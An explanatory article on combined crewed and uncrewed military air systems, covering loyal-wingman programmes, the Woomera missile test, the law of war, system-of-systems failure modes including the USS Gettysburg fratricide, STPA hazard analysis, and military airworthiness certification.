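# Assurance and ethics of combined crewed and uncrewed military air systems

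## What a combined crewed and uncrewed air system is

A combined crewed and uncrewed air system is a group of military aircraft, some with pilots on board and some without, that fights as one unit with the help of satellites, ground stations and the radio links between them. The newest aircraft in these systems are uncrewed escorts, jets that fly with piloted aircraft and carry out tasks given by the crews of those aircraft. Manufacturers often call such a jet a loyal wingman or a wingman drone, and the United States calls it a Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA). The US Air Force ordered its first two types into production in June 2026. Australia, Turkey and China have flown similar aircraft.

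Engineers would call the combined system a system of systems, because different organisations buy, run and change its parts independently, and because the parts together can do things that none of them can do alone. For example, a radar plane may detect a target hundreds of kilometres away but have no weapon to fire at it. If a radio links the plane to an escort that carries a missile but cannot see the target, the pair can attack.

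An uncrewed escort flies itself, unlike older drones such as the MQ-9 Reaper, a long-endurance American aircraft whose crew flies it from the ground through a satellite link and works its cameras and weapons by hand. One set of software keeps the escort in the air and on course (flight autonomy), and a separate set works out how to carry out its assigned task (mission autonomy). A cruise missile also flies itself, but it cannot land and fly again as an escort does. A drone swarm is a large number of small aircraft that coordinate among themselves and, unlike escorts, need no piloted aircraft with them.

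### The parts and what passes between them

A piloted fighter is usually at the centre of the system. Its crew assesses the situation, decides what to do and assigns tasks to uncrewed escorts, which fly nearby or well ahead with sensors, weapons or jamming equipment. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* lists strikes, reconnaissance and electronic warfare among the jobs the US Air Force has in mind for them, all with minimal direction from nearby pilots. According to FlightGlobal (2026), the first escorts will do less, as their mission software will initially be limited to using air-to-air weapons and communicating with crewed aircraft, which means taking tasks from a pilot and sending back sensor data.

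In a 2026 test from Edwards Air Force Base in California, an F-22 pilot directed an MQ-20 Avenger, an older jet drone that its manufacturer, General Atomics, uses as a stand-in for newer escorts. Army Recognition reported that the messages between the two aircraft covered manoeuvres, waypoints and whole mission tasks, such as patrolling an area of sky or engaging an airborne threat. For a whole task, the pilot sets the goal and the software works out how to fly it. Aerospace America calls this intent-based command, and it should let one person manage several aircraft. Pilots have so far mostly used a tablet to give these orders, but TWZ notes doubts about how well a tablet works in a single-seat jet, where the pilot has no other crew member to share the work.

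A command aircraft directs other aircraft and passes them data. The E-7A Wedgetail, for example, is a Boeing 737 airliner with a large radar along its back and a cabin of operators at consoles. It flies well behind the fighters, and its radar reaches much further than theirs. Ground stations launch and recover the escorts, and can also direct them in flight.

Satellites do three jobs. Navigation satellites, such as those of the American GPS, give each aircraft its position and the exact time, which military radios need to stay synchronized. Communication satellites relay messages between aircraft that are too far apart to reach each other directly. Sensing satellites photograph the ground, pick up radar signals or detect the heat of a missile launch. Communication and sensing satellites matter little over a test range at home, where the aircraft are close together, but would matter a great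 deal over the western Pacific.

The datalink is a radio connection that carries data and orders between aircraft, satellites and ground stations. Unlike a voice radio, it lets machines act on what they receive without anyone repeating it aloud. This also lets a wrong position or a false identification spread through the group as fast as a correct one.

### One engagement from start to finish

Military planners call the steps of an attack, from finding a target to judging the result, the kill chain. The usual American list has six steps. A single fighter can carry out all six, but a combined air system divides them among several aircraft. A test in Australia on 8 December 2025 shows how.

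Over the Woomera range in South Australia, an MQ-28A Ghost Bat, an escort that Boeing designed and builds in Australia, fired an AIM-120 radar-guided missile at a jet-powered target drone. It was working with an F/A-18F Super Hornet, a two-seat fighter, and an E-7A. The three had taken off from separate places. Boeing (2025) published the order of events, which fits the six steps like this:

| Step | What it involves | Who did it at Woomera |
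|---|---|---|
| Find | Detecting something that may be a target | The Super Hornet, which provided the sensor coverage |
| Fix | Establishing where it is and what it is | The Super Hornet |
| Track | Following it closely enough to aim | The Super Hornet, with the data going to all three aircraft |
| Target | Choosing weapon and shooter, and deciding to attack | The Ghost Bat moved into position; the E-7A authorised the attack |
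| Engage | Firing the weapon and guiding it | The Ghost Bat fired |
| Assess | Judging the result | Not stated |

On this account, the aircraft that fired did not need to detect its target itself. The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025) also concluded that the Ghost Bat seems to have served as a launch platform, using what the other two aircraft detected. Boeing's announcement advertised "autonomous end-to-end combat capabilities", which is hard to reconcile with Boeing's own list. The Ghost Bat flew itself, moved into position for the shot and released the weapon, but people in other aircraft identified the target and decided to fire.

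Before the engagement, an operator aboard the E-7A took what Boeing calls custodianship of the Ghost Bat, with oversight of safety and of the attack. The Super Hornet's crew, flying in formation with the Ghost Bat, identified the target and made the track. The E-7A operator, rather than the Super Hornet's crew, then authorised the shot, relying on that track.

The Ghost Bat's software was only one of several automatic systems in the chain, which also included the missile. At long range, an AIM-120 spends most of its flight steering towards a predicted meeting point and correcting its course from radio updates. It switches on its own small radar only near the end. An aircraft therefore has to keep tracking the target after launch, and Boeing did not say which one did. The missile works the same way when a piloted fighter fires it.

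The Australian Department of Defence (2025) confirmed that the missile destroyed the target, though The Aviationist pointed out that the accompanying video did not show the hit. Boeing claimed the first air-to-air engagement with an AIM-120 by an autonomous aircraft. This claim is narrow, because Turkey's Kizilelma had fired a different missile at a target about a week earlier. The department said only that the Ghost Bat was one of the first aircraft of its kind to carry out such an engagement.

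The test supports a fairly modest conclusion. Three aircraft from one air force, on a closed range, passed data on one target between them and hit it. Neither Boeing nor the department mentioned jamming, a second target or civilian traffic. An Australian wing commander said the team had gone from idea to missile shot in nine months. That is quick for integrating a weapon on any aircraft, but it leaves little time to learn how the combination might fail.

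In December 2026, Newdick and Rogoway (2026) reported in *Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drops Its First Air-To-Ground Weapon* that, in a later test, the aircraft had released a small guided bomb at a ground target on a US Navy range in California. The aircraft routed itself to the release point to reduce its exposure to simulated threats, and then a Boeing operator at a ground station authorised the attack. The aircraft's design therefore does not determine whether the person who authorises an attack is in a radar plane or on the ground.

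### Why air forces want them

The first reason is that modern fighters cost so much, and take so long to build, that Western air forces cannot buy enough of them. FlightGlobal describes uncrewed jets as a way around both limits. The US Air Force set out to pay less than roughly $30 million for each uncrewed escort, about a third of the price of an F-35, the standard new American fighter. It keeps the actual price secret but says it is meeting or beating that goal.

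That comparison covers little beyond the purchase of the aircraft. An escort still needs fuel, mechanics, a base and somebody to direct it. The US Air Force pays for the mission software separately, through licences. An AIM-120 missile costs the same whichever aircraft carries it, and an escort sent ahead to shoot will use up missiles as fast as a fighter would.

The second reason is numbers, which follows from the first. American planners no longer assume that they would control the sky in a war with a major power, because possible opponents now have more and better aircraft. Aerospace America reported from a panel on the programme that the escorts are supposed to "claw back" the lost advantage. Every extra aircraft also gives the enemy another thing to track and shoot at. But at $30 million, an escort is far too expensive to throw away. For truly expendable weapons, the Air Force intends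 to buy nearly 28,000 cheap cruise missiles over five years, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force plans to field 500 CCA drones by 2032* (2026). The escort falls between those missiles and a fighter, since a commander could accept losing some escorts, though not many.

An uncrewed escort can also reduce the risk to pilots by flying closest to the enemy's missiles, where a pilot would be most likely to die. Pat Conroy, Australia's minister for defence industry, called the Ghost Bat "a vital layer of protection for our aviators" in a statement quoted in TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile* (2025). How much safer the pilot becomes depends on the datalink. A pilot who must stay within radio range of the escort can stay only so far from the danger, and if jamming shortens that range, the pilot has to move closer or let the escort continue without direction.

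### Where the programmes stand in late 2026

The United States has the largest programme. On 17 June 2026 the Air Force gave production contracts to General Atomics for the FQ-42A Vengeance and to Anduril for the FQ-44A Fury. The prototypes have a Y before these designations. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives a target of more than 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. In September Troy Meink, the Secretary of the Air Force, accelerated the plan, saying that at least 500 would be in service by 2032.

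Meeting both targets would mean going from about 150 aircraft to 500 in about two years. The Air Force's request for 2027, the first to include production funding, was $996.5 million. That would buy about 33 aircraft at $30 million each if all of it were spent on aircraft. The target is possible, but it depends on budgets that Congress has not yet passed.

The software is further behind than the airframes. The Air Force has put six companies in a pool and is paying three of them (Anduril, Shield AI and Collins Aerospace) to compete. A government-owned software standard should let any of their products run on either aircraft. The Air Force will choose a main supplier of the mission software by summer 2027, about a year after ordering the aircraft into production.

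Flight testing has moved quickly, with one serious interruption. A YFQ-42A crashed shortly after take-off in California in April 2026, and the type stopped flying for about six weeks before returning with a software fix. In July a YFQ-44A became the first of the American escorts to fire a missile, in a test that the U.S. Air Force said emphasised human oversight of the weapon's release. The YFQ-42A fired one in November. *YFQ-42 Vengeance Becomes First CCA to Fire AMRAAM from Internal Weapons Bay* (D'Urso, 2026) describes a staged approach, in which the aircraft first carried inert missiles so that engineers could check its handling and its data connection to the weapon. Both shots used a live missile against a digital target that existed only as data. They showed that the aircraft can release the weapon safely and pass it a target but, unlike the Australian test, could not show a hit on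 a real aircraft.

In the summer of 2026, piloted fighters flew beside both American types of escort without directing them. In early October, an F-22 pilot directed one of the new aircraft for the first time, giving a single YFQ-44A what the Air Force called high-level tactical directives, which the escort's software turned into manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks. *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* (D'Urso, 2026) notes that the Air Force will at first pair its escorts only with the F-22. A year earlier, an F-22 pilot had directed an MQ-20 from a tablet over Nevada, according to *The pilot of an F-22 just controlled a drone wingman in flight* (Defense One, 2025). Directing one escort is easier than directing several. In November, several American escorts flew in formation for the first time, and Shield AI's software had them practise tactics for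 fighting aircraft beyond visual range, according to *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026).

Australia is working on a smaller scale. The day after the Woomera live-fire test, its government announced new funding for the Ghost Bat, about AUD1.4 billion according to *Australia announces new funding for MQ-28A after live-fire test* (Kadidal, 2025). The funding includes six Block 2 aircraft, an improved version that the air force intends to use operationally.

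Europe's two large projects both start from a new piloted fighter. France, Germany and Spain plan theirs as the centre of the Future Combat Air System (FCAS), with uncrewed aircraft around it and a shared data network that they call the combat cloud. Dassault Aviation of France and Airbus, which represents German interests in the fighter, argued throughout 2025 over who would control the design, and the year ended without the decision the governments had promised. The dispute is mostly about the fighter. France needs one that can land on an aircraft carrier and deliver nuclear weapons, while Germany has no carrier. The countries could share a network without sharing a fighter, so the parts of FCAS could in principle continue even if the countries stopped building them together.

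The Global Combat Air Programme (GCAP), run by Britain, Italy and Japan, has gone more smoothly. In 2025 the main companies from the three countries set up a joint firm, Edgewing, to design the fighter, which the governments want in service by 2035. The joint work centres on the piloted aircraft, and plans for the uncrewed escorts that might fly with it are less settled.

Turkey, by contrast, started with the uncrewed jet. The Kizilelma, made by the drone maker Baykar, fired a Turkish Gökdoğan missile in late November 2025, and video of the test showed the missile hitting its target. China paraded several types of uncrewed combat jet through Beijing in September 2025, and its air force has released footage of one, the GJ-11, flying with piloted J-20 fighters. China also has a two-seat J-20, and many foreign analysts expect the second crew member to direct drones. The parade and the footage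 reveal little about which aircraft gives orders to which, or what an uncrewed escort does when it stops receiving orders.

### Three rules of the law of war

In war, any of these systems would have to obey the same law as a piloted fighter. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) sets out the three rules that matter most here. The United States never ratified it but accepts a version of each rule. Distinction requires an attacker to tell combatants and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and to aim only at the former. In air combat, the typical failure is mistaking an airliner for a bomber. Proportionality forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker expects harm to civilians that would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule does not require the two sides to suffer equally, though people often use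 the word that way. An enemy aircraft over a crowded city is a lawful target, but falling wreckage may make it wrong to shoot it down there. Precaution requires an attacker to do everything feasible to check what the target is, to choose the weapon and the moment that endanger civilians least, and to call the attack off if the facts turn out to be different.

The treaty places much of the duty of precaution on "those who plan or decide upon an attack". When a fighter operates alone, it is usually clear who that is. At Woomera, one crew identified the target, an operator in a second aircraft gave permission, and a third, uncrewed aircraft moved into position and fired. If the target had turned out to be an airliner, the operator could have blamed the crew's identification, the crew could have said that they never gave the order, and both might have blamed the software or the link.

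Every system of this kind raises two questions. The first is what evidence would justify confidence that it will behave acceptably in war as well as on a test range. The second is who decides when it uses force and is responsible for the result.

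## Why safe parts can make an unsafe whole

An air force gathers most of its safety evidence one aircraft at a time, because authorities approve each type of aircraft separately. That evidence does not show that a group of aircraft is safe, since a group can do harm while every part of it works as its makers intended. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) gives an example from the Navy. Some aircraft were ferrying missiles, and one pilot carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. An antenna was in the dummy's way, so the weapon software switched to another missile with a clearer path, which was live. Apparently nobody knew the software was designed to do this. An engineer checking the pilot's actions against the plan, or the software against its design, would have found no fault.

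### What counts as a system of systems

*Architecting Principles for Systems-of-Systems*, by the American systems engineer Mark Maier (1998), gives the usual definition of a system of systems, which has two conditions. Operational independence means that each part can still do useful work if someone takes the whole apart. Managerial independence means that the parts actually do operate independently, because separate organisations buy them and keep running them for their own purposes. The IEEE reference page *Systems Of Systems* lists three more characteristics. Such systems spread over a wide area, evolve piece by piece, and show emergent behaviour, which is behaviour that comes from the interaction of the parts and that no part shows alone. Emergent behaviour may be the whole purpose, as it was in the Woomera test, or an accident, like the live missile.

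Maier left geographic spread and complexity out of the definition. An air-defence network with one buyer and one commander poses much the same design problem whether it fits inside a warship or covers hundreds of square miles. A missile is complicated, but it is not a system of systems, because its motor and seeker are useless apart and one organisation can redesign both together. No single organisation can redesign all the parts of a system of systems. An escort programme that wants GPS satellites to work differently, for example, has to persuade their operators, who also serve most of the world's ships and phones.

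The parts of a combined air system differ in how well they meet these two conditions. Piloted fighters, radar planes and navigation satellites easily meet both, since they all did useful work before escorts existed. The escort is a doubtful case. It has its own programme and budget, and the Ghost Bat that dropped a bomb in California needed only a ground station to direct it. But an escort with no controller at all could do little of what an air force buys it for. Mission software fails the operational condition because it does nothing without an aircraft, yet the US Air Force buys it separately from the aircraft and from different companies.

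Maier thought that systems meeting only one of his conditions tended to run into trouble. His example was the International Space Station. National agencies built its modules independently, but the station needed a particular Russian module to stay in orbit, and NASA had little power to make Russia deliver it on time. Separate suppliers likewise build an escort's airframe and its mission software, and neither has much military use without the other.

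How much authority the centre actually has also matters. Maier called a system directed if a central authority runs it for a set purpose, and collaborative if the centre cannot compel the members. The group at Woomera was directed, because one air force owned all three aircraft. If an American escort flew with an Australian radar plane, each country would decide when to update its own software and what its crews may authorise. Maier warned that people who mistake a collaborative system for a directed one will rely on cooperation that may not happen.

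### A shared interface for mission software

Maier argued that when the parts are independent, a central designer can design only the interfaces between them, and that the greatest dangers are also at those interfaces. The US Air Force has built its escort programme around such an interface, a government-owned standard for mission software called the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA). The standard separates mission autonomy from the airframe and its flight autonomy, so that the Air Force can replace one side without replacing the other. The split may also help with safety, because engineers can change the tactics without modifying the software that keeps the aircraft in the air.

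The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force validates open architecture, expands Collaborative Combat Aircraft ecosystem* announced in February 2026 that two suppliers had begun flight tests with the standard, Collins Aerospace on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI on the YFQ-44A. But in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Working with Collins, Shield AI to Build Autonomy Software* (2026), Collins said its software had controlled a YFQ-42A for more than four hours while an operator on the ground sent it commands, whereas Shield AI said it still expected its first flights on the YFQ-44A "in the coming months". Only one pairing of software and airframe had therefore demonstrably flown. To show that the software is interchangeable, the Air Force would have to move each supplier's software to the other aircraft and find that it still behaved safely.

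The US Navy has also used A-GRA interfaces. ASDNews' *Navy Demos AI-Enabled Autonomy for Future Collaborative Combat Aircraft* describes a test in December 2025 in which Shield AI's software flew two target drones off California. A virtual F/A-18 assigned the drones areas to defend, and they responded when two simulated enemy aircraft approached. This suggests that the interface can work on quite different aircraft. Since the fighter was simulated, the test could not show how a crew in a real cockpit would manage the drones.

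A shared interface can ensure that the receiver can read a message, but not that both sides mean the same thing by it. If a pilot orders an escort to hold, one supplier's software might make it circle a fixed point, while another's might make it keep station on the pilot's aircraft. Both could comply with a standard that defined only the format of the order. A position report can also be correctly formatted but half a minute old. Maier noted that the architecture of a military system includes the operators' shared assumptions. Armed forces build these up through training, and a software standard cannot supply them.

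### Too many combinations to test

Interchangeable software also makes testing harder, because it adds to the combinations that an air force might fly. Suppose a combined air system has ten types of platform, counting aircraft, satellites and ground stations, each with three software versions in service. That gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations. At one test flight a day, trying each once would take about 162 years. A fourth version of each would raise the number to 4¹⁰, or 1,048,576. These figures leave out the weather, the number of escorts and the state of the links, any of which could change the result.

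Air forces can reduce the number of combinations to test by approving only a few sets of versions for use together, though this gets harder when other services and allies choose their own updates. Testers can also cover every pair of versions instead of every full combination. With ten platforms, each flight tests 45 pairs, so fewer than twenty well-chosen flights would be enough. These flights should catch faults that depend on two parts, but they can miss faults that need three or four conditions at once. According to Leveson and Thomas, one assumption behind traditional safety analysis is that engineers can study interactions two at a time and then add up the results.

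Mathematical proof can replace some of the testing. Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues (2021), in *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams*, modelled a pilot working with a software copilot in an air taxi. They specified what the pilot and the software would each do, then proved that the team would meet its safety requirements if both behaved as specified. For example, if the pilot disagreed that a position sensor was unreliable, the aircraft would not switch to another. Such a proof covers every situation in the model, far more than test flights can, but its conclusions may not hold in flight if the model's assumptions are wrong. This proof assumed that the pilot answers the software's warnings, and the researchers left late or missing answers to future work.

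### Chains of links and shared causes of failure

A longer chain is also more likely to fail. Suppose an attack depends on five radio links in series, each of which works 98% of the time and fails independently of the others. The chance that all five work is 0.98⁵, or about 90%, so about one attempt in ten would fail even though each link fails only one time in fifty.

The usual remedy is a backup. If two links run side by side and each is down 2% of the time, both are down together only 0.04% of the time (0.02 × 0.02), provided their failures are unrelated. But if half of each link's downtime comes from a single cause that stops both, such as a fault in the satellite time signal that both radios use, both are down just over 1% of the time, about 25 times as often. Jamming can also be a shared cause, as can a software error, because four escorts running the same faulty program will all make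 the same mistake.

Leveson and Thomas describe a fault on an airliner in 2013 that both created a hazard and disabled the safeguard against it. The manufacturer of the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries had calculated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. The aircraft had a system for directing smoke out of the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered this system, so its valves could not open.

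### How USS Gettysburg shot down a friendly fighter

Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and narrowly missed a second. No uncrewed aircraft took part, but the ship, like a combined air system, depended on identification signals, a datalink, radars on other platforms and crews who share a plan. The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later.

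The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the Harry S. Truman carrier group, which Houthi forces in Yemen were attacking with drones and anti-ship missiles. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that the cruiser had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the rest of the group, and that a shortage of refuelling ships had cut a ten-day joint exercise to two days. Nobody from the Gettysburg helped plan the air strike the carrier launched that evening. The team in the cruiser's combat information centre, the room where the crew tracks aircraft and controls weapons, did not understand when or how the jets would return.

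Two systems should have marked those jets as friendly. Identification Friend or Foe (IFF) sends a radio query, and a friendly aircraft answers with a code. Link 16, the main American military datalink, shares each aircraft's report of its own position. Link 16 was down for about three hours earlier that evening, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025). The IFF had been failing intermittently during the voyage. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes investigators on several kinds of fault, including out-of-date returns on the screen and returns that did not match the radar tracks shared between ships.

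The Houthis responded to the strike sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence, which surprised the cruiser's captain. As the defending aircraft flew back to the carrier, a new team was taking over in the combat information centre, unaware that the IFF was not working. The crew had reduced the coverage of the ship's main radar so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead, an E-2D Hawkeye, was having trouble with its radar. The cruiser's crew believed that all friendly aircraft had already landed. When two jets appeared on screen as unknown contacts, the crew mistook them for anti-ship cruise missiles.

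The cruiser fired two missiles about a minute apart. The crew of the first jet, a tanker that had just refuelled the second, saw a missile turn towards them and ejected before it hit. The other missile passed about 100 feet from the second jet. Somebody called "Stop shooting at us" over a voice circuit, but the officer commanding the watch gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes.

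The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), blames too little joint training, poor cohesion in the group and a crew that did not challenge the decision to fire forcefully enough. It does not mention IFF or Link 16. Investigators called the captain's decision "neither reasonable nor prudent", and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) reports that they also faulted the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. They found that "multiple data points" should have shown the aircraft to be friendly (Washington Times, 2025). Yet a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF software problem affected ships "across the board", and the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting the combat system.

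These explanations are compatible. The faulty IFF left the jets without a friendly label, which looked like evidence of an enemy because the crew believed the IFF was working. If they had known about the fault, they would have had a reason to check further. The poor planning and training might have done no harm that night if the IFF had worked. Equipment failed here, unlike in the ferry flight, but the failure brought down an aircraft only because the other checks were weak at the same time. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk that had built up in the group.

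An uncrewed escort returning that night might have been in more danger than the jets, because it would have had no crew to see the missile turn or radio the ship. Engineers would have had to give it another way to do both.

### Looking for unsafe interactions in advance

Traditional safety analysis mostly estimates how likely each part is to fail. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, identifies how orders and information could lead to harm even if nothing breaks. In an invented example of its use, a fighter pilot is about to hand over an escort to an operator aboard a radar plane, and the operator's datalink has just come back after 90 seconds without new data.

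The analysts begin by listing losses, which are outcomes that the people concerned find unacceptable. Here these might include deaths aboard a friendly or civilian aircraft, loss of the escort and mission failure. They then identify hazards, which are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. For example, the escort might attack an aircraft that nobody has confirmed as hostile, or fly too close to a friendly one. Leveson and Thomas advise against listing possible causes of these hazards, such as a broken datalink, at this stage, because analysts who start from one cause tend to overlook others. The analysts then turn each hazard into a design rule that forbids it, such as a rule that the escort must never attack an aircraft without confirmation based on current data.

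Next the analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who gives orders to whom and what information comes back. The pilot and the operator can both assign tasks to the escort, permit it to fire and order it to abort. The escort reports its position, fuel and current task. The pilot and the operator also exchange messages to offer and accept control. Each works from a picture of the situation, which *From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) calls a process model. After 90 seconds without data, the operator's picture may be badly wrong, since an aircraft flying at 250 metres per second will have moved 22.5 kilometres.

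The analysts then go through the orders one by one and look for unsafe control actions. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) lists four ways in which an action can be unsafe. For the handover, they could work out like this:

| How the action is unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Someone takes it in the wrong circumstances | The pilot hands over while the operator's data is 90 seconds old |
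| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The pilot flies out of radio range without handing over |
| It comes too early or too late | The pilot gives up control before the operator accepts it, so for a time nobody can stop the escort |
| It lasts too long or not long enough | The pilot keeps sending orders after the operator has taken over |

Finally, the analysts write causal scenarios to explain how each unsafe action could happen and what harm would follow. Suppose the pilot orders the escort to attack an unidentified aircraft, learns that it is friendly and cancels the attack. The escort receives the cancellation, but the radar plane does not, because its link is down. The link returns and the pilot hands control of the escort to the operator. The operator's screen still shows an approved attack, while the escort reports that it has no task. The operator assumes the order got lost and sends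 it again, and the escort fires on the friendly aircraft. If the specification allowed for short outages, every machine has worked as specified, and both people have acted sensibly on the information they had.

Several design changes could address this scenario. Screens could show the age of each piece of data, permission to fire could lapse at every handover, and the software could block a handover until both controllers' records match the escort's. But if the pilot is about to leave radio range, blocking the handover leaves the escort with no controller, which is the second danger in the table. STPA reveals this kind of conflict but does not determine how to resolve it.

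Researchers have applied the method to crewed and uncrewed aircraft several times. *Systems theoretic process analysis Applied to manned-unmanned teaming* (Robertson, 2019) uses it on an uncrewed wingman planned by the US Air Force Research Laboratory, and argues that earlier studies dealt with reliability instead of safety. *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* (Kopeikin, 2024) extends the method to look for gaps, overlaps and mismatches of authority between controllers. Applied to a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft, the extended method found causes that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. *A Model-Based and System-Theoretic Approach to Design Advanced Autonomy* (Pennington, 2024) analyses a loyal wingman with another extension, STPA-Coordination. *Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson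 and colleagues, 2025) develops that work further.

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the scenarios that older methods found, and more, at lower cost. However, they advocate the method, and Leveson supervised both Robertson's and Kopeikin's MIT theses. Finding more hazards also does not necessarily prevent more accidents. STPA gives no probabilities, so a team with a long list of scenarios still has to judge which ones matter most.

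A Norwegian study, *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications* (Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues, 2026), came closer to real operations. It applied STPA-Coordination to a military certification course in which trainees managed up to three drones and alternated between directing the mission and looking after the aircraft. When they switched roles, trainees sometimes could not tell whether a message was an order or a colleague's suggestion, which delayed tasks. Automatic alerts were also sometimes so frequent that trainees missed some. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, but the trainees were unsure whether the drones would continue a task and which sensors they would favour.

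## Airworthiness and certification when software learns and changes

STPA can show how an escort might cause harm, but somebody still has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough to let it fly. Air forces have long-established rules for that decision, but the rules are based on the assumption that people write an aircraft's software line by line and rarely change it. Suppliers now train some mission software on data or in simulation, and air forces expect to update it often.

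### Four kinds of approval

When people call a military aircraft certified, they may mean any of four things. Airworthiness is its fitness to fly safely in a stated configuration and within stated limits. System safety covers anything that might hurt people or destroy equipment, including accidents on the ground and in handling weapons. Mission effectiveness is its ability to do its job against an enemy. Legality depends on whether armed forces could use its weapons within the law of war. Different people judge each one:

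| | United States | United Kingdom | Continental Europe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airworthiness | Each armed service's own airworthiness authority | The Military Aviation Authority | National military authorities, such as Germany's Luftfahrtamt der Bundeswehr |
| System safety | Acquisition officials, whose rank must rise with the risk | Senior officers called duty holders, who answer personally for risk to life | Procurement agencies and armed forces, under national rules |
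| Mission effectiveness | Each service's test organisation, with oversight from the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) | The armed services' test and evaluation units | National test centres and air forces |
| Legality | Military lawyers | Defence ministry lawyers | Defence ministry lawyers |

*Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues, 2020) defines certification as a decision by an independent body that a system complies with regulations. Only the airworthiness decision clearly fits that definition. Even there, the American authorities belong to the service that is buying the aircraft, although they are outside the office that runs the programme.

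An aircraft can pass one of these checks and fail another. The Navy jets ferrying missiles may all have been airworthy, but the test plan and the weapon software were unsafe together. Some F-35s have been airworthy but not effective. By the end of September 2025, Lockheed Martin had delivered 158 F-35s with a new set of computers. To keep the new hardware stable, the programme had disabled some combat functions that older F-35s already had, and DOT&E reported that the US services had not yet received any combat-capable aircraft of this version. An aircraft carrying a laser designed to blind people permanently might pass every check except legality, because a 1995 treaty protocol bans such weapons.

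### How the established method works

The US armed services start from MIL-HDBK-516, a handbook of airworthiness criteria for the whole aircraft, from structure and engines to software. Engineers choose the criteria that apply to a particular aircraft and agree with the airworthiness authority on the evidence needed to satisfy each one. For an uncrewed escort, they can drop the criteria for ejection seats but have to include the ground station and datalink. If the aircraft doesn't meet a criterion, engineers can estimate the resulting risk and ask an official to accept it instead of grounding the aircraft.

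They estimate that risk with MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety, which combines the severity of a possible accident with its probability:

| Probability | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
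| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

An accident is catastrophic if it kills or permanently disables somebody, or costs at least $10 million. An uncrewed escort priced anywhere near $30 million would therefore be a catastrophic loss if it crashed in an empty desert, even though nobody was in danger. A programme manager can accept a medium risk, but a serious risk goes to the executive in charge of a group of programmes, and a high risk goes to the service's top acquisition official.

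Software needs different treatment because it does not wear out. A programming error is there from the first day and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise, so engineers have no good way to estimate the probability of failure in advance. MIL-STD-882 instead sorts software into five categories by how much control it has. Software in the highest category, "autonomous", controls dangerous hardware without leaving anyone time to intervene. "Semi-autonomous" software leaves time for a person or a separate safety device to step in. The third category covers commands that need something else to complete them, the fourth covers software that only informs people's decisions, and the fifth covers software with no effect on safety. An escort's autopilot belongs in the highest category just after take-off, when the aircraft is too low for anyone to save it. Since a crash would be catastrophic,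 engineers have to apply the strictest checks, including analysis of the code itself. US policy on autonomous weapons defines "autonomous" and "semi-autonomous" differently, based on who selects the target.

In continental Europe, each country certifies its own military aircraft. The national authorities work together through the European Defence Agency, where they wrote the European Military Airworthiness Requirements (EMARs), modelled on the EU's civil rules. EMAR 21, for example, covers type certificates and the approval of companies that design and build aircraft, and EMAR 145 covers maintenance firms. The EMARs are binding only in countries that adopt them. Their main benefit is letting one country accept another's findings without repeating the work, which would matter for a shared aircraft such as the FCAS fighter.

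NATO has a separate standard for uncrewed aircraft, STANAG 4671. It applies to fixed-wing aircraft weighing between 150 and 20,000 kilograms that fly in the same airspace as other traffic. Since these aircraft carry no one, it is meant to protect people on the ground and in other aircraft. General Atomics designed the MQ-9B, a successor to the Reaper, to meet it, and Britain's Military Aviation Authority gave its version, the Protector, a type certificate in 2025. The standard excludes the carriage and release of weapons, and also what it calls non-deterministic flight, in which the crew cannot predict what the aircraft will do. An uncrewed escort that works out its own manoeuvres and fires missiles could fall under both exclusions.

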